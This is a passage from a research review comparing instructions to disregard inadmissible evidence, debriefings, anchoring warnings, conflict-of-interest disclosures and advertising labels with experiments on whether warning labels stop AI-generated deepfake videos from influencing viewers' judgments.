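|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassin and Sommers: recording was illegal | 24% guilty | 79% | 55% | 56% |
| Kassin and Sommers: recording was inaudible | 24% guilty | 79% | 24% | 0% |
| Golding and Hauselt: speaker should not have said it | 9.33 | 6.58 | 6.71 | 95% |
| Golding and Hauselt: speaker meant someone else | 9.33 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 45% |
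| Engel and colleagues: evidence is inadmissible | 56% guilty | 94% | 82% | 69% |
| Engel and colleagues: wiretap violated his rights | 56% guilty | 94% | 83% | 70% |
| Engel and colleagues: disregarding is hard, please try | 56% guilty | 94% | 75% | 49% |

The gap between 55% and 24% suggests that many of Kassin and Sommers's students were unwilling to ignore the illegal recording. If they had been unable to, the judge's reason for excluding it would have made no difference. They may have thought that a man who had confessed was probably guilty, however the police found out. Wistrich and colleagues describe jurors like these as doing "rough justice." The students were legally wrong to use the recording, but their inference about what happened may have been sound.

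Unwillingness is only part of the explanation. Golding and Hauselt's students had no reason to blame the teaching assistant for what someone else had done, yet almost half of the effect remained. The R of zero for the inaudible recording comes from a single experiment, and the reason to disregard the confession was about as strong as possible, because a recording no one can hear is not evidence that anyone confessed.

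Engel and colleagues' results fit this pattern in part. Explaining that the wiretap violated the man's constitutional rights worked no better than the plain instruction, presumably because it gave participants no reason to doubt the confession. Asking people to make an effort worked better than the plain instruction, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also offered some participants 50 cents for matching the majority verdict of people who had not heard the wiretap, and about 75% of those offered the money convicted. This doesn't show whether people can disregard the wiretap when paid to, because most of the people who had not heard it voted guilty, so a participant who predicted the majority correctly would also have convicted.

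Explaining why evidence is inadmissible does not always help jurors disregard it. In a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel, jurors disregarded hearsay whether or not the judge gave a legal reason, but they disregarded a prior conviction only when the judge gave no reason. A legal explanation may remind jurors how relevant the evidence seems without giving them a reason to doubt it.

Another way to make people discount evidence is to make them suspicious of whoever introduced it. Steven Fein and colleagues tested this in two 1997 experiments, which Sandberg and colleagues summarize. In the first, some mock jurors read a newspaper article in which the defense lawyer questioned why the press had printed incriminating information about the defendant. In the second, the lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony and questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing it. In both, suspicious jurors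 reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never encountered the information. Judges must appear impartial, so in a real trial one of the lawyers would have to raise these suspicions.

### Can a stronger package do better?

Sandberg and her colleagues tried to combine these ideas in two online trials. Their fictional defendant had shot a man in a bar fight and claimed self-defense, and the inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. They tested four additions to the judge's standard instruction:

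- The defense lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised the conviction because its case was weak.
- The judge explained that the conviction was too old to be very relevant.
- Jurors promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors gave advice on how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

In the first trial, the researchers randomly assigned 322 people to 16 groups, one for every combination of the four additions. No single addition had a significant effect; only the interaction of all four did. The researchers reported that the share of not-guilty votes rose from 48% with no additions to 60% with all four. But the 48% appears to be the average across all 16 groups. According to the published coefficients, about 54% of the group with no additions voted not guilty, so the difference was about six percentage points, or roughly one juror in a group of 20.

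The second trial compared 624 people in four groups. The conviction rate was 43.5% among those who never heard about the old conviction, 44.7% among those who heard about it without objection, 46.5% among those who also received the standard instruction, and 37.2% among those who received the instruction and the full package. The rates did not differ significantly overall. The rate with the full package was significantly lower than with the standard instruction alone only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in just one direction (p = 0.049). The ordinary two-tailed test gave p = 0.098.

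This trial provides very little evidence about whether jurors disregard what they are told to, because the old conviction had raised the conviction rate by only 1.2 points, leaving hardly any influence for an instruction to remove. Sandberg and her colleagues nevertheless took the standard instruction's lack of a significant effect as further evidence that such instructions fail. If the package did reduce convictions, it lowered them below the rate among jurors who never heard of the old conviction. Jurors who received the package may have overcorrected, but a simpler explanation is that the defense lawyer persuaded them that the prosecution's case was weak. That argument could persuade jurors whether or not they had heard inadmissible evidence. The researchers could have checked this by giving the same argument to a group that never learned of the conviction.

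### Do judges do better?

Judges are trained and experienced in setting evidence aside, and they understand why the rules exclude it. They often hear evidence before deciding whether to exclude it, and in a trial without a jury, the same judge then gives the verdict. Wistrich and colleagues tested whether judges can ignore inadmissible evidence by giving written cases to 265 judges at five conferences. Each case came in versions with and without the inadmissible information.

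In one case, judges decided how much the victim of a trucking accident should receive for the loss of an arm. Some had read how much the victim's lawyer demanded in settlement talks, and the case materials reminded the judges that such talks are inadmissible at trial. Judges who had read a demand for $175,000 awarded $612,000 on average, compared with about $1.4 million from judges who had seen no figure. When the demand was $10 million, judges who had read it awarded $2.2 million on average, compared with $808,000 from those who had seen no figure.

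In a contract dispute, the plaintiff had been recorded admitting to his lawyer that he had never asked for what he was now claiming. Among judges who had not heard the recording, 56% ruled for him, compared with 29% of those who heard it and ruled it privileged. In a sexual assault case, 49% of judges convicted the defendant when they knew nothing about the complainant's sexual history, compared with 20% of those who heard about it and ruled it inadmissible. Reactance is unlikely to explain these results, because the judges had excluded the evidence themselves and nobody had ordered them to ignore it.

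Some judges anticipated the difficulty. On the questionnaire for the contract case, several wrote that they would withdraw, and one drew and ticked an extra box labeled "recuse self."

Judges did better with some kinds of evidence. They ignored a confession obtained in violation of the defendant's right to counsel. They also ignored what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had been justified in carrying it out. Wistrich and colleagues point out that these cases directly involved constitutional rights, which may have made the judges more determined to disregard the evidence. If so, this complicates the lesson of the Kassin and Sommers experiment, because an illegally obtained confession can still be true, and people strongly committed to a rule may be able to follow it even when it excludes true evidence.

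The study mostly compares judges who excluded the information with judges who never saw it, so it shows that judges often failed to neutralize the information, though they may have partly discounted it. It also had no jurors for comparison. An earlier experiment by Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos did. Both the judges and the other adults in it learned that evidence of safety improvements made after an accident was inadmissible, but the evidence influenced both groups about equally, so expertise evidently doesn't always prevent such influence.

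### Is an AI label like an instruction to disregard?

Like a judge's instruction, an AI label gives people a reason to change how they use what they see. The two usually differ in when they appear, what people are asked to do and what kind of reason they are given. Some of these differences could make a label more effective than an instruction, and others could make it less effective.

Jurors normally hear an instruction after the evidence, when they may already have built it into their account of the case. A label often appears before or alongside the content, as the words "AI GENERATED" did on the Talarico ad, which should help viewers who notice it to doubt the content from the start. Results from jurors may therefore understate how well labels work, although Gilbert's experiment with smiling faces gives some reason to doubt that an early warning makes much difference.

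A label seldom tells viewers to disregard anything, so they have less to resist but are also asked to do less. A juror knows that she is supposed to remove the evidence from her reasoning, while a voter who reads "AI GENERATED" might conclude only that the committee used modern software. In Engel and colleagues' study, the wiretap kept about 69% of its influence despite an explicit instruction to disregard it. It would be surprising if labels regularly did better just because they don't ask for any correction.

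The most important difference lies in the reason a label gives for disregarding the content. A label that viewers understand on a fabricated video of a politician taking a bribe is similar to learning that a recording is inaudible, because it removes the grounds for believing the bribe happened. The same label on an argument about whether colleges should pay their athletes is more like learning that the police lacked a warrant, because it describes how the message was produced but doesn't undermine the argument's reasons. The juror research therefore predicts that labels will reduce belief in fabricated events more than they reduce the persuasiveness of arguments, even if people notice and understand both labels equally well.

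Content that mixes real and invented material should fall somewhere in between. A voter who understands the label on the Talarico ad could still choose to hold the real tweets against him, like a juror who uses a genuine but illegally obtained confession. The voter, unlike the juror, breaks no rule by doing so. Researchers would need to ask her about the invented remarks separately from the tweets to find out whether the label had failed.

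Fein's experiments suggest that a label might work better if it gave people a reason to distrust whoever made the content. An "AI GENERATED" label identifies the tool but not the maker's motive. A notice that disclosed a motive, such as what a chatbot is trying to persuade its user of, would be closer to the defense lawyer's objection. But a platform or government agency that questioned a campaign's motives would have the same problem as a judge, because many viewers expect it to be impartial.

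Finally, jurors who deliberate can remind one another which evidence the judge told them to disregard, and they can reach a proper verdict even if they privately believe something else. A voter who watches the Talarico ad while scrolling through a feed usually has no one to remind her of the label, and she never has to explain her vote.

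## Have warnings and disclosures removed bias in other settings?

Outside the courts, people also learn things and are then given reasons to discount them. Psychologists have to undo the deceptions in their experiments, advisers often have to disclose who pays them, and some countries require notices on retouched photographs. These warnings and disclosures have mostly reduced bias less than their designers hoped, but some versions worked much better than others.

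### Debriefing after an experiment

Psychologists who deceive participants normally debrief them afterward by explaining the deception. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether this restores people's earlier beliefs. In two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers gave them invented scores, telling some that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. They then told participants that the scores were random and unrelated to their answers.

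After a plain debriefing, which told them the scores were fake, students with high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students with low scores did. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. A student told that she scored 24 may remember that her friends confide in her, and still take this as a sign of insight after learning that the score was fake. A longer "process" debriefing, which also explained how beliefs can outlast the evidence for them, generally removed the students' false beliefs about themselves. Students who had only watched also kept false impressions of the performers after the plain debriefing. A voter watching a deepfake is more like these observers, but Ross and his colleagues claimed success for the process debriefing only in correcting people's beliefs about themselves.

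Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, tested a fuller debriefing on false memories. In their second experiment, 439 students watched a video of a theft. Leading questions falsely suggested to about half of them that the thief had taken a camera (it was a wallet) and that a woman's jacket was red (it was gray). Some students then received no debriefing, and some received a typical one, which revealed that the study contained misinformation. Others received an enhanced one, which also explained how memory errors happen and identified the camera, but not the red jacket, as false. The table shows how many of the students who had accepted each false detail still chose it about a week later.

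| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (named in the enhanced debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The general explanation of memory errors had little effect on people's memory of the jacket, so their memory of the camera probably improved because it was named. This complicates the lesson of the 1975 experiments, because understanding how a bias works did not help people find the particular belief they needed to correct. An "AI GENERATED" label on an ad that mixes real and invented remarks has the same limitation as the typical debriefing, since it doesn't identify which remarks are invented.

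Feelings may be harder to undo than beliefs. In one part of Stefanie Miketta's dissertation, participants felt worse after fictitious players excluded them from a virtual ball-tossing game. Even a revised debriefing that researchers had considered especially effective did not change this, and some effects lasted several hours.

### Warning people about an arbitrary number

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. The review chapter *Anchoring effect* reports it in price estimates, legal judgments and negotiations, among other areas.

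*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) tested whether warnings could prevent anchoring. In its fifth experiment, 408 University of Virginia students estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. Most first copied an ID number of around 1,930 and judged whether the number of physicians was higher or lower. Students who received no ID number guessed 219 on average, while one group that did guessed an average of 745 before reading any warning.

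Seven groups were warned that a number in their heads could influence their answers and were asked not to let it. The warnings differed in detail and timing. Some correctly said that a large number would raise people's estimates, and one wrongly said that it would lower them. In every group, the average estimate remained significantly above 219.

Three groups that learned the correct direction before comparing the numbers gave average estimates of 487, 539 and 501. With 219 as C and 745 as U, R is between 51% and 61%. These figures are rough, because 745 comes from only about 45 students and the differences between the warned and unwarned groups were not significant. But the warnings probably had some effect. Students who read one after answering lowered their estimates significantly, and those who learned the correct direction gave lower estimates than those who learned the wrong direction,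 who averaged 641.

The students did not know how much the number had influenced their guesses, and many did not realize it had influenced them at all. They thought it had influenced other people more than themselves, and even those who reported no influence guessed 365 on average. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, offering a restaurant dinner for the most accurate answer did not noticeably reduce anchoring either.

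Wilson and his colleagues also argued that a number can influence people who never compare it with the quantity they are estimating, but Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman found in 2002 that this effect was fragile. The students in the warning experiment did make the comparison, though, and anchoring after such a comparison is very reliable. The Many Labs project, a large replication effort, reproduced it across 36 samples in 2014.

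Warnings may work better when people come up with the starting number themselves. For example, a person estimating the freezing point of vodka might start from that of water and adjust downward, and a warning can prompt further adjustment. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich reported in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005) that warnings and payments for accuracy helped when people generated the starting number but not when the experimenters supplied it. A supplied number seems to bring to mind reasons why it might be right, and thinking harder does not remove them. The test of warnings had only 48 participants, so this distinction is tentative.

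*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment he ran with Don Moore on whether warning people about the motives behind a suggested number reduces its influence. They asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have been trying to sway them in some direction. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the disclosures had no significant effect. But the experiment had only about 14 students for each combination of suggestion and disclosure, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

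### Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest

A doctor has a conflict of interest when she recommends a drug whose manufacturer pays her. Disclosing such a conflict is supposed to let the person being advised discount the advice, but it can also change how the adviser behaves.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), an article with the same title as the dissertation, tested both people who give advice and people who receive it. At Carnegie Mellon University, 147 students took part as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their own estimate was to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. For some of the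 advisers paid for high estimates, a bold, underlined note below the suggestion disclosed how the adviser was paid.

The six jars contained $18.16 on average. The dissertation gives these results:

| Average per jar | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Adviser rewarded for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser rewarded for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
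| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their suggestions significantly more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect estimators to discount their advice, or they may feel morally licensed to mislead someone who "has been warned." Estimators seemed to discount the disclosed advice more, but the difference was not significant and was too small to offset the extra exaggeration. They made significantly larger errors with disclosure than without it. They also earned less, though that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

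The experiment was flawed because advisers tended to undervalue the jars. An inflated suggestion was therefore often closer to the truth, and discounting it could make an estimate worse. In a follow-up with 261 people, participants estimated the sale prices of Pittsburgh houses, which they could judge better. Disclosure raised the average suggestion of advisers who benefited from high estimates from about $236,000 to $255,000. Estimators reduced the suggestions by about $26,000 with disclosure and $11,000 without it, and their final estimates did not differ significantly between the two conditions. They earned significantly less with disclosure, by 37%.

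These experiments show the combined effect of a disclosure rule on both parties. They cannot give R for disclosure alone, because estimators with and without the notice received different advice. Even the larger discounts in the house experiment might be partly due to more extreme suggestions, which people could have distrusted without a disclosure.

A later direct replication of the house experiment again found that disclosure made advisers' suggestions more biased. It found little or no effect on how much recipients discounted the advice or how accurate they were, although the combined data from both experiments showed that disclosure left recipients financially worse off. In other experiments, disclosure made advisers less biased in some contexts. After a disclosure, a client may also feel pressure to comply with an adviser she no longer trusts, because refusing would imply that he is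 dishonest.

Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. But a doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe her biased advice, so her patient cannot tell how much to discount it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers who care about their reputations. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

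### Notices on retouched photographs

Israel passed a law in 2012 requiring notices on advertisements that use digital editing to make models look thinner, and France introduced a similar requirement in 2017. Lawmakers hoped the notices would stop viewers from comparing themselves with the edited bodies.

Amy Slater, Marika Tiggemann and colleagues reported in 2012 that young women were less dissatisfied with their bodies after viewing fashion images with warning labels than after viewing the same images without them. In 2013, Tiggemann, Slater and colleagues published two more experiments, with 120 and 114 female students. Each student saw fashion advertisements with no label, a general label saying that the image had been altered, or a specific label saying what had been changed. Neither label had a significant effect on body dissatisfaction in either experiment. Among women who often compared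 their appearance with other people's, the specific label was associated with greater dissatisfaction.

That last result was unexpected and applied to a subgroup, so it is weaker evidence than the lack of an overall benefit. An eye-tracking experiment published in 2014 offers a plausible explanation: Belinda Bury, Tiggemann and Slater found that specific labels directed women's gaze toward the body parts they mentioned. In 2020, a meta-analysis of the available experiments by Elisa Danthinne, Francesca Giorgianni and Rachel Rodgers found no overall benefit of labels for body image.

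The notices may fail even when viewers believe them. A woman can know that an editor slimmed a model's legs and still see the result as the ideal that other people expect. Her dissatisfaction with her own body does not depend on believing the photograph is accurate, so a notice may not relieve it. The same could be true of the unease people feel after watching a deepfake.

### Sponsorship labels on advertising

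Sponsorship labels identify advertising that resembles a news article, television program or personal recommendation. Researchers usually explain the labels' effects with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to the model, people learn over their lives what advertisers want, which tactics they use and how to respond. When someone recognizes a tactic, she interprets it differently. A shop assistant's compliment, for example, starts to look like part of a sales pitch. She may then resist, but she may also decide that the tactic is fair or that she wants the product anyway.

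A label can start this process only if people notice and understand it. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested this in 2016 with an advertisement designed to look like a news story. In their first experiment, 242 people each saw one of 12 versions, which varied the label's position and wording. Seventeen people, or 7%, recognized the story as advertising. People recognized it more often when the label used the words "advertising" or "sponsored," and when it appeared in the middle or at the bottom of the page instead of the top. In a second experiment with 60 people, eye tracking showed that about 90% looked at a label in the middle, compared with 60% at the bottom and 40% at the top.

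People who recognized the advertisement generally judged it more negatively, but they may have been more skeptical to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned labels. A 2020 meta-analysis of many sponsorship disclosure experiments, by Martin Eisend and colleagues, found that labels increased recognition and resistance and lowered opinions of the brand. Sponsorship labels therefore reduce persuasion on average, but most of these experiments compare only L with U, so they don't show whether the labels neutralize it.

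Labels can also help the advertiser by making the brand more memorable. In a 2012 experiment by Sophie Boerman, Eva van Reijmersdal and Peter Neijens, 116 people watched a television program with a three-second sponsorship notice, a six-second notice, or none. Those who saw a notice were more likely to remember the brand, which could benefit the sponsor if a sleeper effect follows.

### Why considering the opposite works better than a warning

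In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two instructions meant to reduce bias. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Those given no special instruction accepted the study they agreed with, criticized the other, and became more extreme in their views. Asking students to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not prevent this. The researchers told a third group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favored the other side. These students did not become more extreme.

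People can follow an instruction to be unbiased only if they can tell when they are being unfair. Asking them to consider the opposite gives them a specific task, which is to think of reasons against a claim. They can then weigh those reasons in their judgment without having to guess how much the claim influenced them.

The technique also reduces anchoring. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested it in 2000 on 60 German car experts, who valued a used car after its owner suggested a high or low price. The two suggestions produced valuations about 1,000 marks apart. When the owner also asked the experts what might be wrong with the suggested price, the gap fell to about 350 marks. By this measure, the technique reduced the anchor's influence by roughly two thirds but did not neutralize it.

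Asking people for more counterarguments can strengthen a bias. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that asking people to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently increased their hindsight bias. The difficulty of finding ten apparently convinced them that the actual outcome had been inevitable.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. The comparison showed them how far off the biased advice was, which disclosing the adviser's payments could not do.

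### Which settings most resemble AI labeling?

Sponsorship labels are the closest match to AI labels. Both are short notices about where a message came from, both often appear in a crowded feed, and people can ignore both. The main difference is that only sponsorship labels reveal a motive. A campaign can use AI to illustrate a true claim, and a viewer who knows this has less reason to resist the message than one who discovers a hidden advertisement.

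Notices on retouched photographs are at least as close a comparison for labels on realistic AI images, because they also tell people that software has changed what they see. But the experiments on these notices measured how women felt about their own bodies, not whether they believed that an event took place. The results are therefore a better guide to a deepfake's emotional effects than to its effects on factual beliefs.

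Debriefing resembles a label on a wholly fabricated video because both can remove every reason to believe a claim. Debriefing gives people much more help than a small label they scroll past, since the person who deceived them explains the deception directly. But a debriefing, like most instructions to jurors, always comes after people have received the information, while a label can come first.

The conflict-of-interest experiments are most relevant to advice and to rules that might change how people make content. People running a campaign could feel freer to exaggerate once their ad carries a label, though showing users a notice would not necessarily make a chatbot more misleading. Experiments that add a label to a fixed video cannot detect whether labeling changes what people make.

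Anchoring is the least similar to AI labeling. The students had little idea how many physicians the phone book listed, and the ID number was not meant to be evidence. By contrast, a voter who sees a labeled deepfake can draw on what she already knows about the politician and look for a reliable account of what happened.

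## Does a warning that a video is fake stop it from influencing judgment?

A fabricated confession is a good test of a warning because a viewer who knows it is fake has no reason to believe it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people such confessions in three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Two of the experiments also included people who never heard the confession, a baseline that earlier studies of deepfake warnings lacked.

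### The faked confessions

In the first two experiments, Americans read a short introduction to John Carter, an invented local government official, and then watched a one-minute video that looked like secret footage from a bar. *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper by Clark and Lewandowsky, includes the script. Carter says he took the money, asks what the point of a job like his is "if you can't take the odd bribe," and mentions that the cash is in a safety deposit box in Jersey.

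The researchers filmed an actor playing Carter and used this footage as the "real" video. To make the deepfake, they swapped in another actor's face. For the control group, they added slot-machine noise to the original to drown out Carter's admission of a crime, so these viewers just saw a man talking quietly in a bar.

Before the video, some participants read a specific or generic warning, along with a brief explanation of what deepfakes are. The specific warning read, "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video." The generic one only told participants to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos." After the video, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") through 0 ("impossible to say") to 3 ("definitely yes"), and explained their answers in their own words.

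The first experiment compared the control group with people who saw the deepfake after the specific warning. The warned viewers' average guilt rating was 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, so the warning did not neutralize the video. They also considered Carter less suitable for public office. But this experiment had no unwarned viewers of the deepfake, so it could not show how much the warning had helped. The second experiment added them, along with groups who saw the real video:

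| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating words obscured (control) | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real | Generic | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real | Specific (and false) | 1.29 | 65.8% |

### How much influence did the warning leave?

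For the specific warning on the deepfake, C is −0.29, U is 2.14 and L is 0.62:

R = (0.62 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29) = 0.91 / 2.43 ≈ 37%

The last column of the table gives a higher figure, (47.1 − 10.4) / (86.5 − 10.4), or about 48%. The two figures differ because the warning made some viewers less sure of Carter's guilt without changing which way they leaned. A viewer who moves from "definitely yes" to "maybe yes" lowers the average rating but still counts as judging him guilty.

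Neither figure is precise, because only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning. The gap of 0.91 points between them and the control group has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.6. Dividing that range by 2.43 gives an R between about 9% and 66%, even before accounting for uncertainty in the unwarned group's average. The evidence that some influence remained is stronger, because in both experiments warned viewers rated Carter significantly guiltier than the control group did.

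The juror research suggested that the warning might work better. Kassin and Sommers's students completely disregarded a recorded confession after learning that it was inaudible, and a warning that a confession is fake should discredit it at least as much. But those students only read about the recording, while participants in the video study watched a man confess.

In the third experiment, participants watched a deepfake of Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, apologizing to her followers because someone had seen her eating a burger. The researchers generated it with AI trained on a three-minute recording of an actor telling an unrelated story. Among British participants who saw it without a warning, 87.5% believed, because of the video, that someone had seen her eating the burger. Among those who received the specific warning, 56% did. Every group saw the confession, so R can't be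 calculated for this experiment, but the warning again helped without persuading everyone to disregard the video.

### Did the viewers believe the warning?

A viewer who thinks a warning is mistaken has a good reason to keep believing the video. In the second experiment, 34 people received the specific warning before watching the deepfake, and 28 of them thought the video was a deepfake. If the video had fully influenced the other six and had no effect on the 28, R would have been about 18%. Disbelief in the warning could therefore explain some of the remaining influence, but probably not all of it.

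Clark and Lewandowsky also separately analyzed the warned viewers who thought the video was fake. In the first experiment, there were 52 of them. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all warned viewers, and 54% relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the second, 47 people thought the video was fake after either kind of warning. Their average rating was 0.43, still significantly above the control group's −0.29, which corresponds to an R of about 30%. In the third, half of the 30 warned viewers who thought the video was fake still relied on the influencer's confession.

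These results are the most surprising in the paper, but they are less conclusive than they look. The researchers seem to have counted anyone who answered at least "maybe yes" as believing that the video was fake. Someone who thinks a confession is probably fake can reasonably remain a little suspicious of the man shown confessing. The viewers who believed the video was fake were also not a random selection, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways.

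Most people who believed the video was fake also seem to have relied more on the video itself than on the warning. In the second experiment, the 28 believers who had received the specific warning explained why they thought the video was fake. Twenty mentioned something about the video, such as visual defects, and 12 mentioned the warning. In the third experiment, 24 of the 30 believers mentioned the video and six mentioned the warning. The same warning might therefore convince fewer people if the deepfake had no visible flaws.

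### What did the generic and false warnings do?

The generic warning did not make viewers more likely to think the deepfake was fake, but it lowered their average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73. This gives an R of about 42%, or 68% when calculated from the share who judged Carter guilty because of the video. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that the warning created general uncertainty, so people trusted what they saw less without deciding it was fake.

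The generic and specific warnings did not differ significantly in their effect on average ratings, though the data don't rule out a moderate advantage for either. The specific warning was clearly better at convincing people that the deepfake was fake. The generic warning also weakened the effect of the real confession, lowering the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49.

A false specific warning on the real video lowered the rating further, to 1.29. Using the unwarned viewers of the real video as U, R is about 64%. R should be 100% for a genuine confession, so the false warning removed over a third of the influence the evidence should have had. The false warning had less effect in the third experiment, where it did not significantly change viewers' beliefs about the influencer or whether they thought the real video was fake.

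A false accusation can also damage a video's credibility without changing opinions about its subject. In a two-wave experiment, Marquart, a communication researcher at the University of Copenhagen, showed people an authentic political video and an accusation that it was misinformation or disinformation. Among the 788 people who completed the second wave, the accusation lowered the video's credibility over three days but did not affect their preferences on the policy it discussed. People can agree with a proposal whether or not they trust a video of someone proposing it, so this result is little help in predicting how a false warning affects evidence of a crime.

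### A larger experiment with an accusation

Spearing and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain split into groups of about 250. Participants read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run crash. It included an account from a witness who saw a white car speeding away, a statement about the harm to the victim's family, and remarks by Christian Whittaker, an invented local politician, about the dangerous road. Most participants then watched a deepfake podcast interview in which a woman says she saw Whittaker driving the car. The control group read only the briefing.

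Some viewers first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false." It appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds. The warning clearly reduced how guilty they thought Whittaker was, but every group that saw the deepfake still thought him significantly guiltier than the control group did. The published test statistics and the nearly equal group sizes imply an R of roughly 60% in the first experiment.

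The scoring in the first experiment could have exaggerated the video's remaining influence. The guilt score combined ratings with written answers. A viewer who wrote that claims about a politician were unconfirmed might have been reporting the accusation accurately, but scored higher than one who did not mention him. However, the researchers found comparable results using only the ratings, and the warning was again only partly effective in the second experiment, which had no written answers.

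Both experiments also tested whether a warning works better when people have another reason to doubt the witness. In the first, the researchers gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier studies had found that listeners often trust foreign accents less. The Indian-accented version made Whittaker seem guiltier, perhaps because British viewers were better at noticing flaws in an artificial voice with a familiar accent. The warning worked about equally well with either accent.

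In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected local doctor or a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Discrediting her made the accusation less influential, but it also made the warning less effective. A similar calculation gives the warning an R of roughly two thirds when she was introduced as the doctor and four fifths when she was introduced as the socialite. Even with a warning, the socialite's accusation had about half the influence that the doctor's had without one.

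If the interview is fake, no witness accused Whittaker, so the supposed witness's reputation should not matter. Yet it still seems to have influenced warned viewers about half as much as unwarned ones. Some warned viewers may have taken the warning as another reason to doubt her testimony, rather than as a sign that she never gave any. The warning's wording allowed that reading, since a claim that is "likely to be false" may still be true.

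These results do not rule out a benefit from making people suspicious of a deepfake's creator, as the defense lawyers in Fein's experiments made people suspicious of the press and the prosecutor. The voiceover discredited the woman in the video rather than its maker. Spearing and colleagues suggest testing warnings that target the creator or explain why the creator may have made the video.

They also suggest that the warning left a gap in people's understanding of the crash, like those described in research on the continued influence effect. The briefing did not identify the driver, so viewers who rejected the accusation had nobody else to blame.

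### Can a fake that nobody believes still hurt a politician?

The Carter and Whittaker experiments measured whether people believed an accusation. A deepfake could also make people like a politician less even if they doubt it is real. Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber tested this with real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026).

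*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments involving more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands over a week in 2021. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seeming to sympathize with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration.

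Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of the politicians still fell. The drop was largest among the politicians' supporters, since opponents already had low opinions of them. Americans who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi, although they did not find it more believable. The deepfakes did not change people's broader political views, such as their opinion of the riot.

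Some participants also read a point-by-point fact-check immediately after the video. It made them even less likely to believe that the video was real but did not repair the politician's reputation. Before watching, others received general advice on spotting fabricated news, which had almost no measurable effect. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, even without an effective correction. This is the opposite of a sleeper effect, but participants saw the video only once, and the damage may last longer in a campaign where voters keep seeing the same attack.

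Neither the fact-check nor the advice was a disclosure label, so the study does not give an R for labels. The comparison group watched a genuine speech rather than no video. If that speech improved people's opinion of the politician, the difference between the groups would exaggerate the harm from the deepfake.

In an experiment reported in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fake evidence of scandals involving sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, whether their makers had used AI or ordinary editing. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it.

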